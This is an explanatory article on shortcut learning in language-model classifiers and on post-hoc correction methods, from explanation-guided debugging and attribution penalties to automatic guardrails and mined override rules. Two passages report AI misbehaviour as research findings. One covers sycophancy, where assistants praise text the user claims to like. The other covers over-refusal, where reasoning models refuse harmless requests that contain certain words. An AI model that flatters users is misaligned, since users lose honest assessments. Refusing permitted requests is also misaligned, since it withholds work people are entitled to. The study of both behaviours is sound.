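# Correcting learned shortcut behaviour in language models after training

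## What a learned shortcut is, and what counts as correcting it after training

A language model learns a task such as sorting reviews or grading answers from examples that pair a text with the correct output, called the label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions match the labels more often. Training does not check which part of the text produced a prediction, so a model can reach high accuracy by using a rule that has little to do with the task. For example, if positive film reviews in the training data often mention Spielberg, a model may predict "positive" wherever the name occurs (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*).

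Such a rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that predicts the label in the training data but that we have no reason to trust when the data change. The shortcut feature is the property of the input that the shortcut uses, here the director's name. The core content is the part of the input that is relevant to the correct label, here the reviewer's remarks about the film.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples from the same source, but fails on examples of a systematically different kind. Shortcuts therefore generalise further than rules that fit only the training examples, but less far than the rule that the designers intended. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom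 left corner and moons in the other two. It easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once position no longer went with shape.

Researchers also use the terms spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data, which becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task. When sorting photographs into land birds and water birds, for example, the background is irrelevant if the aim is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat.

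### Why ordinary training rewards shortcuts

On the training data, using a shortcut feature usually improves the predictions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive by how much, under the assumption that the shortcut feature and the core content are independent once the label is fixed. For a label Y that is 0 or 1 and a shortcut feature with value s, the best prediction on the training distribution satisfies

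log-odds(Y = 1, given the whole text) = log-odds(Y = 1, given the core content) + λ(s),

where λ(s) = log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

Suppose that 95% of the paralegals in a set of biographies are women, but only 5% of the attorneys are. The pronoun "she" then multiplies the odds of "paralegal" over "attorney" by 19. If the rest of a woman's biography favours "attorney" by four to one, the best prediction is still "paralegal", with a probability of about 83%. A model that ignored gender would predict less accurately on this data, so training would push it towards using gender. The same adjustment causes errors when the proportions change.

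Models can also learn shortcuts when the core content alone would have been enough. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear classifier trained on data where the core content predicts the labels perfectly. Standard training still converges to a solution that weights every predictive feature, including shortcut features, in proportion to its magnitude. The survey suggests that larger networks prefer features that are easier to learn or less noisy. A network with many weights can also memorise the few training examples where the shortcut fails, so those examples no longer push it to learn anything better.

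### Three examples

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", and every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The words also overlap fully in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", but the first sentence does not entail the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Training on MultiNLI (MNLI), a large crowdsourced dataset for the task, would encourage this rule, because 2,158 of its examples support it and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261,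 133 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could fit them with another shortcut based on the word "not".

To test the suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer on half of them. Four models that did well on MNLI almost always answered "entailment". Where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would score 50%. BERT, a small language model that was then among the best, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers found HANS hard too, but they scored 75% where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was not, so difficulty alone does not explain why the models did so much worse when the answer was not "entailment". *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song,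 Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same preference for overlap in larger models that learn the task from examples in the prompt.

In MNLI, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but such a correlation does not prove that a given model uses it. To test whether models rely on such features, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) in *UNMASK* had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspected feature while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the tested model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features they examined, and RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same examples, relied on six.

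Gender plays a similar part in predicting people's occupations. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from a public web crawl, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which supplies the label, and the classifier predicts the occupation from the remaining text. A person's training and work history are core content, while first names and pronouns are shortcut features. A simple classifier based on which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Removing first names and swapping the other gendered words changed 5.5% of its predictions.

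Deleting names and pronouns before training narrowed such gaps but did not close them. A classifier could still guess the subject's gender from the cleaned texts about two times in three, where chance was one in two. So the shortcut feature in these biographies is spread over more of the text than a short word list can capture. Matton and colleagues use two of the occupations, paralegal and attorney, which differ sharply in gender balance. In the training portion, women account for 973 of 1,146 paralegals and 8,105 of 21,169 attorneys.

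The remaining example is a shortcut based on the user's stated opinion. A model grading a mathematical solution should judge the steps and the answer, whatever the user thinks of them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants of the time to comment on solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and less positive when the user claimed to dislike it. This tendency to seek approval is called sycophancy. Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between two answers. In 15,000 such pairs, Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. The shortcut therefore comes from the raters, who did reward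 agreement to some extent.

Matton and colleagues ran a controlled test of the effect of a stated opinion by adding a sentence such as "I think this solution is incorrect" to each problem. In their hardest version, 95% of the correct solutions carried that sentence. They measured how often a model scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one; guessing would give 0.5. Six small open-weight models with no training on the task averaged 0.113, because they followed the opinion and almost entirely ignored the mathematics.

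### Groups, worst-group accuracy and two kinds of test

A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. The table gives invented results for a classifier on 2,000 biographies, split into four groups by label and shortcut feature.

| Label | Gender | Biographies | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | Man | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Attorney | Woman | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Paralegal | Man | 50 | 2 | 4% |
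| Paralegal | Woman | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| All | | 2,000 | 1,884 | 94.2% |

The classifier is 94.2% accurate overall, but it misclassifies 48 of the 50 male paralegals. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining label and shortcut feature, which here is 4%. For a task with k shortcuts, Alavi uses the lowest accuracy across all 2^k combinations in which each shortcut either agrees or conflicts with the label.

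Gaps on real datasets can also be wide. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by the presence of a negation word. BERT's test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group. For an image model that predicted hair colour from photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut feature, the average was 94.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Both models had classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so the fault was not visible in their training accuracy.

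An in-distribution test is drawn in the same way as the training data, so it has the same lopsided mix of groups. A shifted test breaks or reverses the link between the shortcut feature and the label. Given the accuracies in the table, the same classifier would score 60% on a test with 500 biographies in each group and 25.8% on one that reversed the proportions. Zhou and colleagues produced a drop of this size by inserting the word "honestly" into texts with emotion labels. They never inserted it where the label was "neutral", always inserted it where the label was "excitement", and used rates in between for two other emotions. BERT trained on these texts scored 91.4% on the in-distribution test and 20.3% when they reversed the pattern.

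A successful correction may lower in-distribution accuracy, because the shortcut helped there. A classifier with 90% accuracy in every group of the table would lose 4.2 points on the in-distribution test and gain 64.2 on the reversed one.

### What counts as correction after training

Post-hoc correction is a change to a trained model, or to its inputs or outputs, that reduces a shortcut without retraining the model from scratch. Examples include a written rule that overrides some of the model's answers, an edit that removes the user's opinion from a prompt before it reaches the model, and a short round of further training. Another is ablation, which sets an internal unit to zero or to its average value to remove its influence.

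The alternative to correcting a shortcut after training is to train again from scratch. For a model such as BERT, which developers first train on general text, this means going back to the general model and repeating the training on the task. McCoy and colleagues did this with 30,000 examples in the style of HANS added to the 392,702 in MNLI. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. But when the added examples left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on them, probably because it had learned from the remaining passives that a passive premise means no entailment.

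Some methods have one version that counts as training again and another that counts as post-hoc correction. Alavi's procedure retrains a whole model on edited inputs, which is training again, but it also has a post-hoc variant that uses less compute because it retrains only the last layer.

The reasons for correcting an existing model are largely practical. As Matton and colleagues point out, training requires labelled data, access to the weights and a lot of computation, and a model's users often have none of these. A fault may also go unnoticed until the model is in use and its training data is no longer available. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's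 pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

There are five main views on where to intervene. Some researchers want people to inspect explanations of a model's predictions and mark what should not have influenced them. Others prefer explicit rules that override the model where it is wrong. A third group would leave the weights unchanged and make the correction in the inputs or outputs when the model is used. A fourth would briefly train the model further on better data, so that the shortcut no longer helps. A fifth hopes to locate the shortcut inside the network and remove it. These groups disagree about how much access and labour a correction may require, how much other behaviour it may disturb, and above all how to identify the shortcut, since, as Alavi notes, two causal models can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable.

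## The view that people should correct a model through explanations of its predictions

Supporters of this view hold that people can correct a model better once they have seen why it made a prediction. Suppose a classifier labels a male paralegal's biography "attorney", and an explanation shows that the word "he" contributed most to that answer. Someone who sees the explanation can specify that pronouns should not count, a correction that applies to every other biography as well. The right label alone would show that the answer was wrong but would not identify the cause. An extra label is even less useful where the shortcut gives the right answer, as it does in most of the training data, because the prediction already matches the label.

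Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (NLP is natural language processing), add that a model often learns more, and faster, from labels with reasons than from labels alone. People asked for feedback on a model also want to say more than which label is correct. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) argue in *XMD* that explanations are meant to identify the correlations that affected a model's decisions, whereas a developer who reweights or extends the training data works without knowing what they are.

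### The debugging loop

Researchers worked out most of this approach before 2023, largely on models that are very small by current standards. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) reviewed fifteen studies and found a common procedure. A developer generates explanations of a model's behaviour, people give feedback on the explanations, and the developer uses the feedback to update the model. The developer can then repeat the process.

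Supporters of this view mainly cite a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to sort newsgroup posts by topic. The dataset, 20 Newsgroups, is full of accidental clues, such as punctuation marks that are more common in one group because of its contributors' writing habits. Crowd workers saw ten predictions with each word scored for importance, and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after every round. Retraining such a simple classifier from scratch took little compute, but this approach becomes less attractive as models grow.

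A developer who sets up such a loop first has to choose a task and a model. Most of the fifteen studies used text classification, probably because people without training can easily say which words should matter to a topic or sentiment. Only two used pre-trained language models such as BERT.

The explanations can be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, for instance by highlighting the words that contributed to it, while a global one describes the model as a whole. Local explanations are more detailed, but people have to read many of them. Some researchers therefore showed people only the wrong predictions, or a small selection with little overlap. Global explanations take less time to read but may not reveal subtle faults. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the false positives for one label, an approach they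 had not seen anyone try in this setting.

People can give feedback as a corrected label, marked words, a rule, a judgement on one of the model's internal features, or an explanation in full sentences. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that marked words show that a word matters but not how. In one of their examples, the premise mentions a blond child and the hypothesis says that the child has brown hair. Marking "blond" and "brown" leaves out the reason for the contradiction, which is that a blond child does not have brown hair. A written explanation includes this reason but is harder to use. Usually, a program translates the explanation into a rule and applies it to unlabelled texts to produce more training data.

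To update the model, the developer can adjust its weights directly, change its training data or change how it is trained. Feedback may come from developers, from experts such as doctors for a classifier of medical records, or from end users who correct the categories a program suggests for their emails.

### Switching off features that people judge irrelevant

Correcting one prediction at a time has a drawback, which is that many local improvements can add up to a worse model. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, therefore asked people to judge the parts of a model instead. A text classifier first turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, and then computes a probability for each label from them:

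p = softmax(Wf + b).

Here f is the list of features, W contains a weight for each pair of label and feature, b is a constant for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Each had 30 features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words.

FIND shows people what a feature responds to with a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activate it. Phrases that activate it more strongly appear in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative should count this feature towards "positive", so a weight towards "negative" would be a fault. If the task is to sort products by type, the feature should not count at all.

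To switch features off, FIND adds a mask Q to the final layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Q has the same shape as W and initially contains only ones, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of Q. Suppose a feature that responds to "she" and "her" has the value 2 for some biography, with a weight of 1.5 towards "paralegal" and −1.5 towards "attorney". It adds 3 to the score for "paralegal" and subtracts 3 from the score for "attorney". Setting the feature's column in Q to zero removes both effects. FIND then trains the final layer a little further on the original data, with Q and the rest of the network fixed, so that the remaining features can take over.

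Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether untrained people could judge word clouds. They trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be useful and others merely fit accidents of the data. Ten crowd workers rated each cloud, and a feature scored higher the better their answers matched how the classifier used it. High-scoring features looked visibly different from low-scoring ones. In two further experiments, people used FIND to improve classifiers trained on biased data, including biographies with a gender bias, and classifiers whose training texts differed from the test texts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later noted that FIND worked better on pronounced faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as a change in the type of product reviewed.

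FIND is a fully post-hoc correction, since it leaves most of the network unchanged. But it depends on the features being few and readable. With 30 features and ten workers for each, a classifier requires 300 judgements. The standard version of BERT has 768 numbers at the same point, which would require 7,680 judgements. Each of these numbers also often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to interpret. In the last step, the final layer may relearn the shortcut through any remaining feature that correlates with gender, because the shortcut still works on the original data.

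More recent work keeps the idea but relies less on people. *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples* (Le, 2026) identifies the units in an intermediate layer that respond strongly to a feature the model should not use, and trains the model to rely on them less. The method needs no extra annotations or balanced data. SHIFT, one of the methods that try to remove shortcuts inside the network, has people judge much finer internal features than FIND does.

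### Penalising attribution on marked words

Another way to use people's feedback is to train the model until the words they marked contribute little to its predictions. A word's contribution is its attribution, and there are several ways to compute it. The simplest, called occlusion, is to hide the word and see how much the model's score changes. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attribution penalty adds a second term:

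total loss = task loss + α × (sum of the squared attributions of the marked words).

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the review "Spielberg's new film is a delight" has the label "positive", and the score is the model's preference for "positive" over "negative". If the score is 3, the model gives "positive" a probability of 95% and the task loss is 0.049. If hiding "Spielberg" lowers the score to 1, the attribution of the name is 2. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 and the total loss is 0.449.

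A better model might also give this review a score of 3, but base it almost entirely on "delight". If hiding the name lowers its score only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.001 and the total loss is about 0.050. The two models make the same prediction and have the same task loss, so training on the label alone would not favour the better one, but the penalty gives it a lower total loss.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used this method on classifiers that treated words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as signs of hate speech. They picked 25 group identifiers from the most influential words of a simple classifier, then trained BERT with a penalty on these words, using posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They trained other versions on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with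 a list of ten words. The penalty was part of BERT's original training for the task, so strictly speaking this was retraining rather than post-hoc correction.

Their preferred attribution method, sampling and occlusion, hides a word and replaces its neighbours with other plausible words, then averages the effect of hiding the word over many replacements. This isolates what the word contributes by itself. Penalising this contribution still lets the model use a group identifier in combination with its context, which is necessary for recognising hate speech against that group.

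As a shifted test, Kennedy and colleagues collected New York Times articles that contained the identifiers. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so any article the classifier flagged counted as a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 measures success on posts from the same source as the training data, and is high only if the classifier finds most of the hate speech and raises few false alarms.

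| BERT version | Gab: F1 | Gab: accuracy on news | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Identifiers deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Penalty on simple occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% | 53.8 | 95.4% |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

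For the classifier trained on Gab, the strong penalty cut false alarms on news from 22% to 10% and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the identifiers reduced these false alarms by about as much but lowered F1 by more than four points, mainly because the classifier missed more hate speech. The weak penalty appeared to improve both measures, though its reduction in false alarms was about as large as the typical variation between runs. For Stormfront, the results were closer together, and the differences in F1 were too small to mean much.

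After training with the penalty, words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose several hundred places in the ranking of influential words, while "Muslim" fell 1,855 places. The fall is unsurprising because the ranking uses the same attribution that the penalty reduced. The news articles are better evidence because they test the classifier's behaviour.

### From a penalty to a tool

Lee and colleagues built XMD so that people who do not program could make this kind of correction. A user supplies a trained classifier and its training data. XMD shows either a single text with its influential words highlighted or a ranked list of influential words across all texts. Clicking "remove" on a word sets its target attribution to 0, and clicking "add" sets it to 1. If the user removes a word from the ranked list, the target applies to every text that contains it. XMD then trains the classifier on the task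 loss plus the distance between the attributions and their targets, and the user can download the updated classifier.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Its accuracy on another collection of film reviews rose from 82.0% to 94.5% or 94.0%, depending on how they measured the distance. On restaurant reviews it rose from 89.0% to 91.8% or 94.4%. On product reviews it went from 89.1% down to 88.4% under one measure and up to 92.3% under the other. In-distribution accuracy also rose slightly.

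Correction was harder for hate speech, where Lee and colleagues tried six ways of reducing the attribution of group identifiers. These varied in the measure of distance and in whether the penalty applied to texts the classifier had got right, texts it had got wrong, or all texts. None improved accuracy on all three outside test sets. On Gab posts, accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 67.9%, compared with 64.5% for the uncorrected classifier. A user with a sensible list of words could therefore have made the classifier worse by choosing the wrong setting.

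### Low attribution without a change in behaviour

A more basic objection is that a model can satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut. The penalty acts on an attribution, which only measures the model's behaviour, and training will exploit any gap between the two. The size of the gap depends on the type of attribution.

Some attributions use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when the input changes very slightly. Let z be the strength of the signal "Spielberg", with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and suppose it adds 3(2z − z²) to the score for "positive". The gradient is 6 − 6z, which is 0 when the name is present. A penalty on this gradient would then be 0, even though deleting the name would lower the score by 3. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, avoid this failure by adding up the gradient as z goes from 0 to 1.

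Occlusion measures the effect of a deletion directly, but it can miss shortcut features that occur more than once. Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the score for "paralegal" if a biography contains "she", "her" or both. In a biography with both words, hiding only one leaves the score unchanged, so each word has an attribution of 0. The penalty is therefore 0, although the gendered pronouns still add 3 to the score. Replacing the neighbouring words as well, as Kennedy and colleagues did, helps when the two pronouns are close together but not when they are several sentences apart.

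The model can also shift its reliance to other words. Names and pronouns are not the only signs of gender in a biography, so a penalty on pronouns leaves plenty of substitutes. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which develops a more recent penalty of this kind, acknowledges the same problem for separate shortcuts, since a model that has several may rely more on some of them when training suppresses only the others. The paper attributes this mainly to a failure to identify all the shortcut features beforehand. That seems right, but it means the method is only as good as the list of marked features.

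Attribution penalties can still work. False alarms on news articles became rarer, and the sentiment classifier improved on other reviews. But when a model has been trained specifically to lower an attribution, a low value is weak evidence that the correction succeeded, so developers need to test the predictions separately.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Explanations can also point to training examples instead of words. If a prediction is wrong, a person may want to know which examples caused it, and correct or delete them. One could find out by removing each example in turn and retraining, but this would take far too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If z is one of n training examples, then

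change in the loss on a test example after removing z ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The vectors g_test and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the test example and on z with respect to the model's weights. H describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. If the result is negative, the model would have done better on the test example without z.

Three of the fifteen studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, including Koh and Liang's, used explanations to help find training examples with wrong labels. All three used simple classifiers, inserted the wrong labels themselves and simulated the person correcting them. The method suits this problem well because each wrong label can be corrected separately. In 2021, Zylberajch and colleagues came closer to addressing shortcuts. They applied influence functions to BERT on natural language inference, had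 people score the influential examples and used the scores to improve the training data.

Shortcuts are harder to correct in this way, since the examples responsible for them usually have the right labels. In the biographies that Matton and colleagues used, male attorneys far outnumber male paralegals. If a classifier mistakes a male paralegal for an attorney, an influence method may well list some of the male attorneys' biographies among the causes. But those biographies contain nothing to correct, and deleting a few dozen of them would hardly change the proportions. The list is useful only as a sign that the dataset as a whole needs rebalancing.

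Computation is a further obstacle for larger models. *Influcoder* (2026) compares several methods on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. For each of 66 facts, the methods had to find the training texts that expressed it among 5,473 candidates, a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. LESS, which compares gradients, took 43 minutes and placed about 50% of the relevant texts among its top 50. A search for matching words found 35%, so gradients helped on this task, but not a great deal. Influcoder trains a small model to imitate the rankings that gradients produce. It found 46% in 7 seconds after nearly 8 minutes of preparation, but it does much worse on kinds of text it has not seen in training.

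A user must also have a particular behaviour in mind before tracing it. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) tries to avoid this by sorting the gradients of all training documents into recurring patterns, without asking about any behaviour. Among 500 patterns, the most coherent corresponded to recognisable behaviours such as refusing a request, doing arithmetic or answering trivia questions. Each pattern covers many similar documents, which fits how shortcuts arise better than a ranking of single documents does. However, the clearest patterns were types of task, and the method has not yet been shown to separate a shortcut from the task in which it occurs.

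### What the feedback costs and how reliable it is

All of these methods need human feedback, which critics say is expensive and inconsistent. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a study in which annotators took twice as long to label a document when they also had to mark the relevant words. Lee and colleagues had two graduate students mark words in 50 texts, which took about 60 seconds per text with XMD, a tool that shows the model's own attributions, and 110 seconds without it. Even at a minute each, going through the 24,353 Gab posts in Kennedy and colleagues' training data would take 406 hours.

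Judging a list of words is much quicker, and Kennedy and colleagues needed only 25 words. This works if the shortcut depends on a few recognisable words. The overlap shortcut in natural language inference does not, because any word can be part of the overlap, and neither does the gender shortcut in biographies once the obvious words are removed.

People are also unreliable judges of reasons. Hartmann and Sonntag mention that people can be impatient and sloppy, and that their explanations are often incomplete or subjective. Explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than choosing it, so a person who labels a text correctly may still give a bad reason. FIND handled disagreement by combining ten people's answers, which multiplies the work. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that its penalty is particularly effective when annotations are noisy, so better training methods can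 make up for some mistakes.

Much of the evidence does not test this problem. Four of the fifteen studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's review simulated the feedback. Lee and colleagues also simulated it when they measured accuracy, using existing annotations for the sentiment classifier and a list of group identifiers for hate speech. A user who gave fairly careful feedback could achieve their results, but a hurried user would probably do worse.

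### Replacing the person with the model's own attributions

Recent work has tried to avoid the need for human feedback. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Their Shortcuts*, propose Shortcut Guardrail, which corrects a classifier already in use. It needs neither the original training data nor any information about the shortcut. The idea is that a strong shortcut can be detected because its tokens have high attributions (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit).

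Guardrail first computes attributions from the gradients of the classifier's predictions to find the tokens the classifier seems to depend on. It then trains a small add-on module to make the classifier's internal representation of a text similar with and without individual tokens. If the representation of a review hardly changes when "Spielberg" is hidden, the name can no longer determine the prediction. Li and colleagues call this training masked contrastive learning. Contrastive training brings the representations of two versions of the same text closer together, and usually moves those of different texts apart.

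The module uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. For a weight matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a typical correction might have 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. A developer can remove the module to get the old model back.

Li and colleagues tested Guardrail on sentiment classification, toxicity detection and natural language inference, with both natural and artificial shortcuts. They report that it improved overall and worst-group accuracy under shifted conditions and preserved in-distribution performance. The table shows three tests with artificial shortcuts. The figures come from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, on its pages *Sentiment Analysis on Yelp-ST*, *Sentiment Analysis on Yelp-Syn* and *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection*.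 The two Yelp tests use restaurant and business reviews and appear to follow the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, who planted words in texts to create shortcuts. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments. Each cell gives overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Yelp-ST | Yelp-Syn | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.5 / 3.0 | 41.9 / 3.5 | 52.2 / 21.6 |
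| DFR: retrain the last layer on balanced data | 37.3 / 4.0 | 43.5 / 20.6 | 53.6 / 24.0 |
| JTT: train again with more weight on earlier errors | 44.0 / 26.6 | 49.0 / 33.3 | 53.2 / 20.8 |
| NFL: keep the model close to its pre-trained state | 44.9 / 15.7 | 47.1 / 18.0 | 53.6 / 26.0 |
| Shortcut Guardrail | 48.8 / 35.3 | 53.0 / 22.0 | 57.2 / 39.6 |

Guardrail had the highest overall accuracy in all three tests and the highest worst-group accuracy in two, even though the other methods intervene during training and can use more information. On Yelp-Syn, JTT had clearly higher worst-group accuracy. The corrected classifiers still performed poorly in absolute terms. An accuracy of 57.2% is low for a task with two labels, and on MultiNLI with an artificial shortcut, Guardrail reached 32.3%, about the same as guessing among three labels. It did much better with natural shortcuts in CivilComments,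 where its worst-group accuracy was 74.8%.

Instead of relying on a person's judgement, the method assumes that a model should not depend heavily on any single token. This is often reasonable, because a positive review usually contains several signs that it is positive. But "delight" may have as high an attribution as "Spielberg", and gradients alone do not show which of them is core content. In "The film was not good", hiding "not" reverses the meaning, so the two versions should have different representations. The results on in-distribution tests suggest that such cases do little damage overall, though an average could easily hide errors on short texts or on negation.

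Guardrail also applies only to shortcuts that consist of particular tokens. The first abstract described a problem with pre-trained language models in general. The revised abstract, which PulseAugur's *New framework mitigates AI model shortcuts at deployment time* quotes in part, is about text encoders. Text encoders, such as BERT, turn a text into a representation for a classifier and are much smaller than current chatbots.

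*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies automatic attribution to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The shortcut is refusing requests that contain certain words, even when the requests are harmless. The method scores each word of a request by its contribution to the final refusal, taking the model's written reasoning into account. It then uses the selected words to build harmless examples for further training. Attribution only guides the choice of training data, and the model learns from the examples rather than from a penalty on its explanations.

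## The view that explicit rules should take over where the model is wrong

An attribution penalty changes the model's weights, so a developer cannot know in advance which predictions it will affect. Supporters of explicit rules want to avoid this by keeping the model's answers on most inputs and writing human-readable rules for the inputs where it fails. A developer can check a rule before using it, test it on stored examples and delete it if it does harm. Inputs that do not meet a rule's condition keep their old predictions.

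Control over which predictions change matters most when a model is part of a larger system. In *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023) point out that other processes may depend on the model's outputs, so developers need to decide which ones change. A correction that raises average accuracy but changes predictions in unexpected places could do more harm than good.

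Some methods with similar names lack these advantages. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put a short learned prefix in front of every input. The prefix is easy to distribute and remove, but it consists of numbers, so nobody can read or edit it as a rule. Writing a rule into the weights is also difficult. According to *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model stores a rule's formula and description mostly in its earlier layers and instances of the rule mostly in its middle layers, so an edit in one place cannot reliably change all of them.

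### Overrides that match text

The simplest rule pairs a text pattern with a label. When an input contains the pattern, a program returns that label instead of the model's answer. Murty, Manning and colleagues tested this in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) on 3,172 Yelp reviews containing the word "star", with rules that labelled reviews giving few stars as negative. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.7%. The one-star rule was triggered by a mostly positive review that reads "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent".

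Another set of patterns replaced slang with plain words, for instance "bomb" with "good" in reviews that also mentioned food. This raised accuracy on reviews containing such slang from 89.1% to 91.9%. But Murty and colleagues also wrote 67 test sentences that use the same words in their ordinary sense, such as one about police finding a bomb at a restaurant. The original model classified all 67 correctly, but the patterns in effect acted as new shortcuts and caused eight errors.

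Overrides also have a problem specific to shortcuts, because an override must assign a label and a shortcut feature does not imply one. If a model relies on "Spielberg", the developer wants it to ignore the name, and neither "positive" nor "negative" would suit every review that mentions him. The developer could instead write rules about the core content, such as "if the biography describes preparing documents for a lawyer, the label is paralegal". This rule would correct the label for some of the male paralegals whom the classifier mistakes for attorneys, but the developer would need many such rules to cover the ways people describe the job.

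### Correction rules mined from errors

A rule can also adjust the model's score without setting the label directly. Suzuki and colleagues write such a rule as X → δ, where X is a set of conditions, such as "age under 40 and occupation teacher", and δ is a number. The model gives each input a score between −1 and 1 and predicts the positive class if the score is above 0. If an input meets all the conditions in X, the rule adds δ to its score.

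A program searches for useful rules in a set of labelled examples. It judges each rule only by the predictions that the rule changes:

support = errors corrected / all errors of the kind that the rule could correct

confidence = errors corrected / (errors corrected + correct predictions spoiled).

Suppose the model wrongly classifies 200 positive examples as negative. A rule that corrects 18 of them and makes two correct predictions wrong has a support of 9% and a confidence of 90%. For each set of conditions, the program picks the δ with the highest confidence among those with enough support. In their experiments, Suzuki and colleagues required a support of 5% and a confidence of 90%, and allowed at most five conditions per rule.

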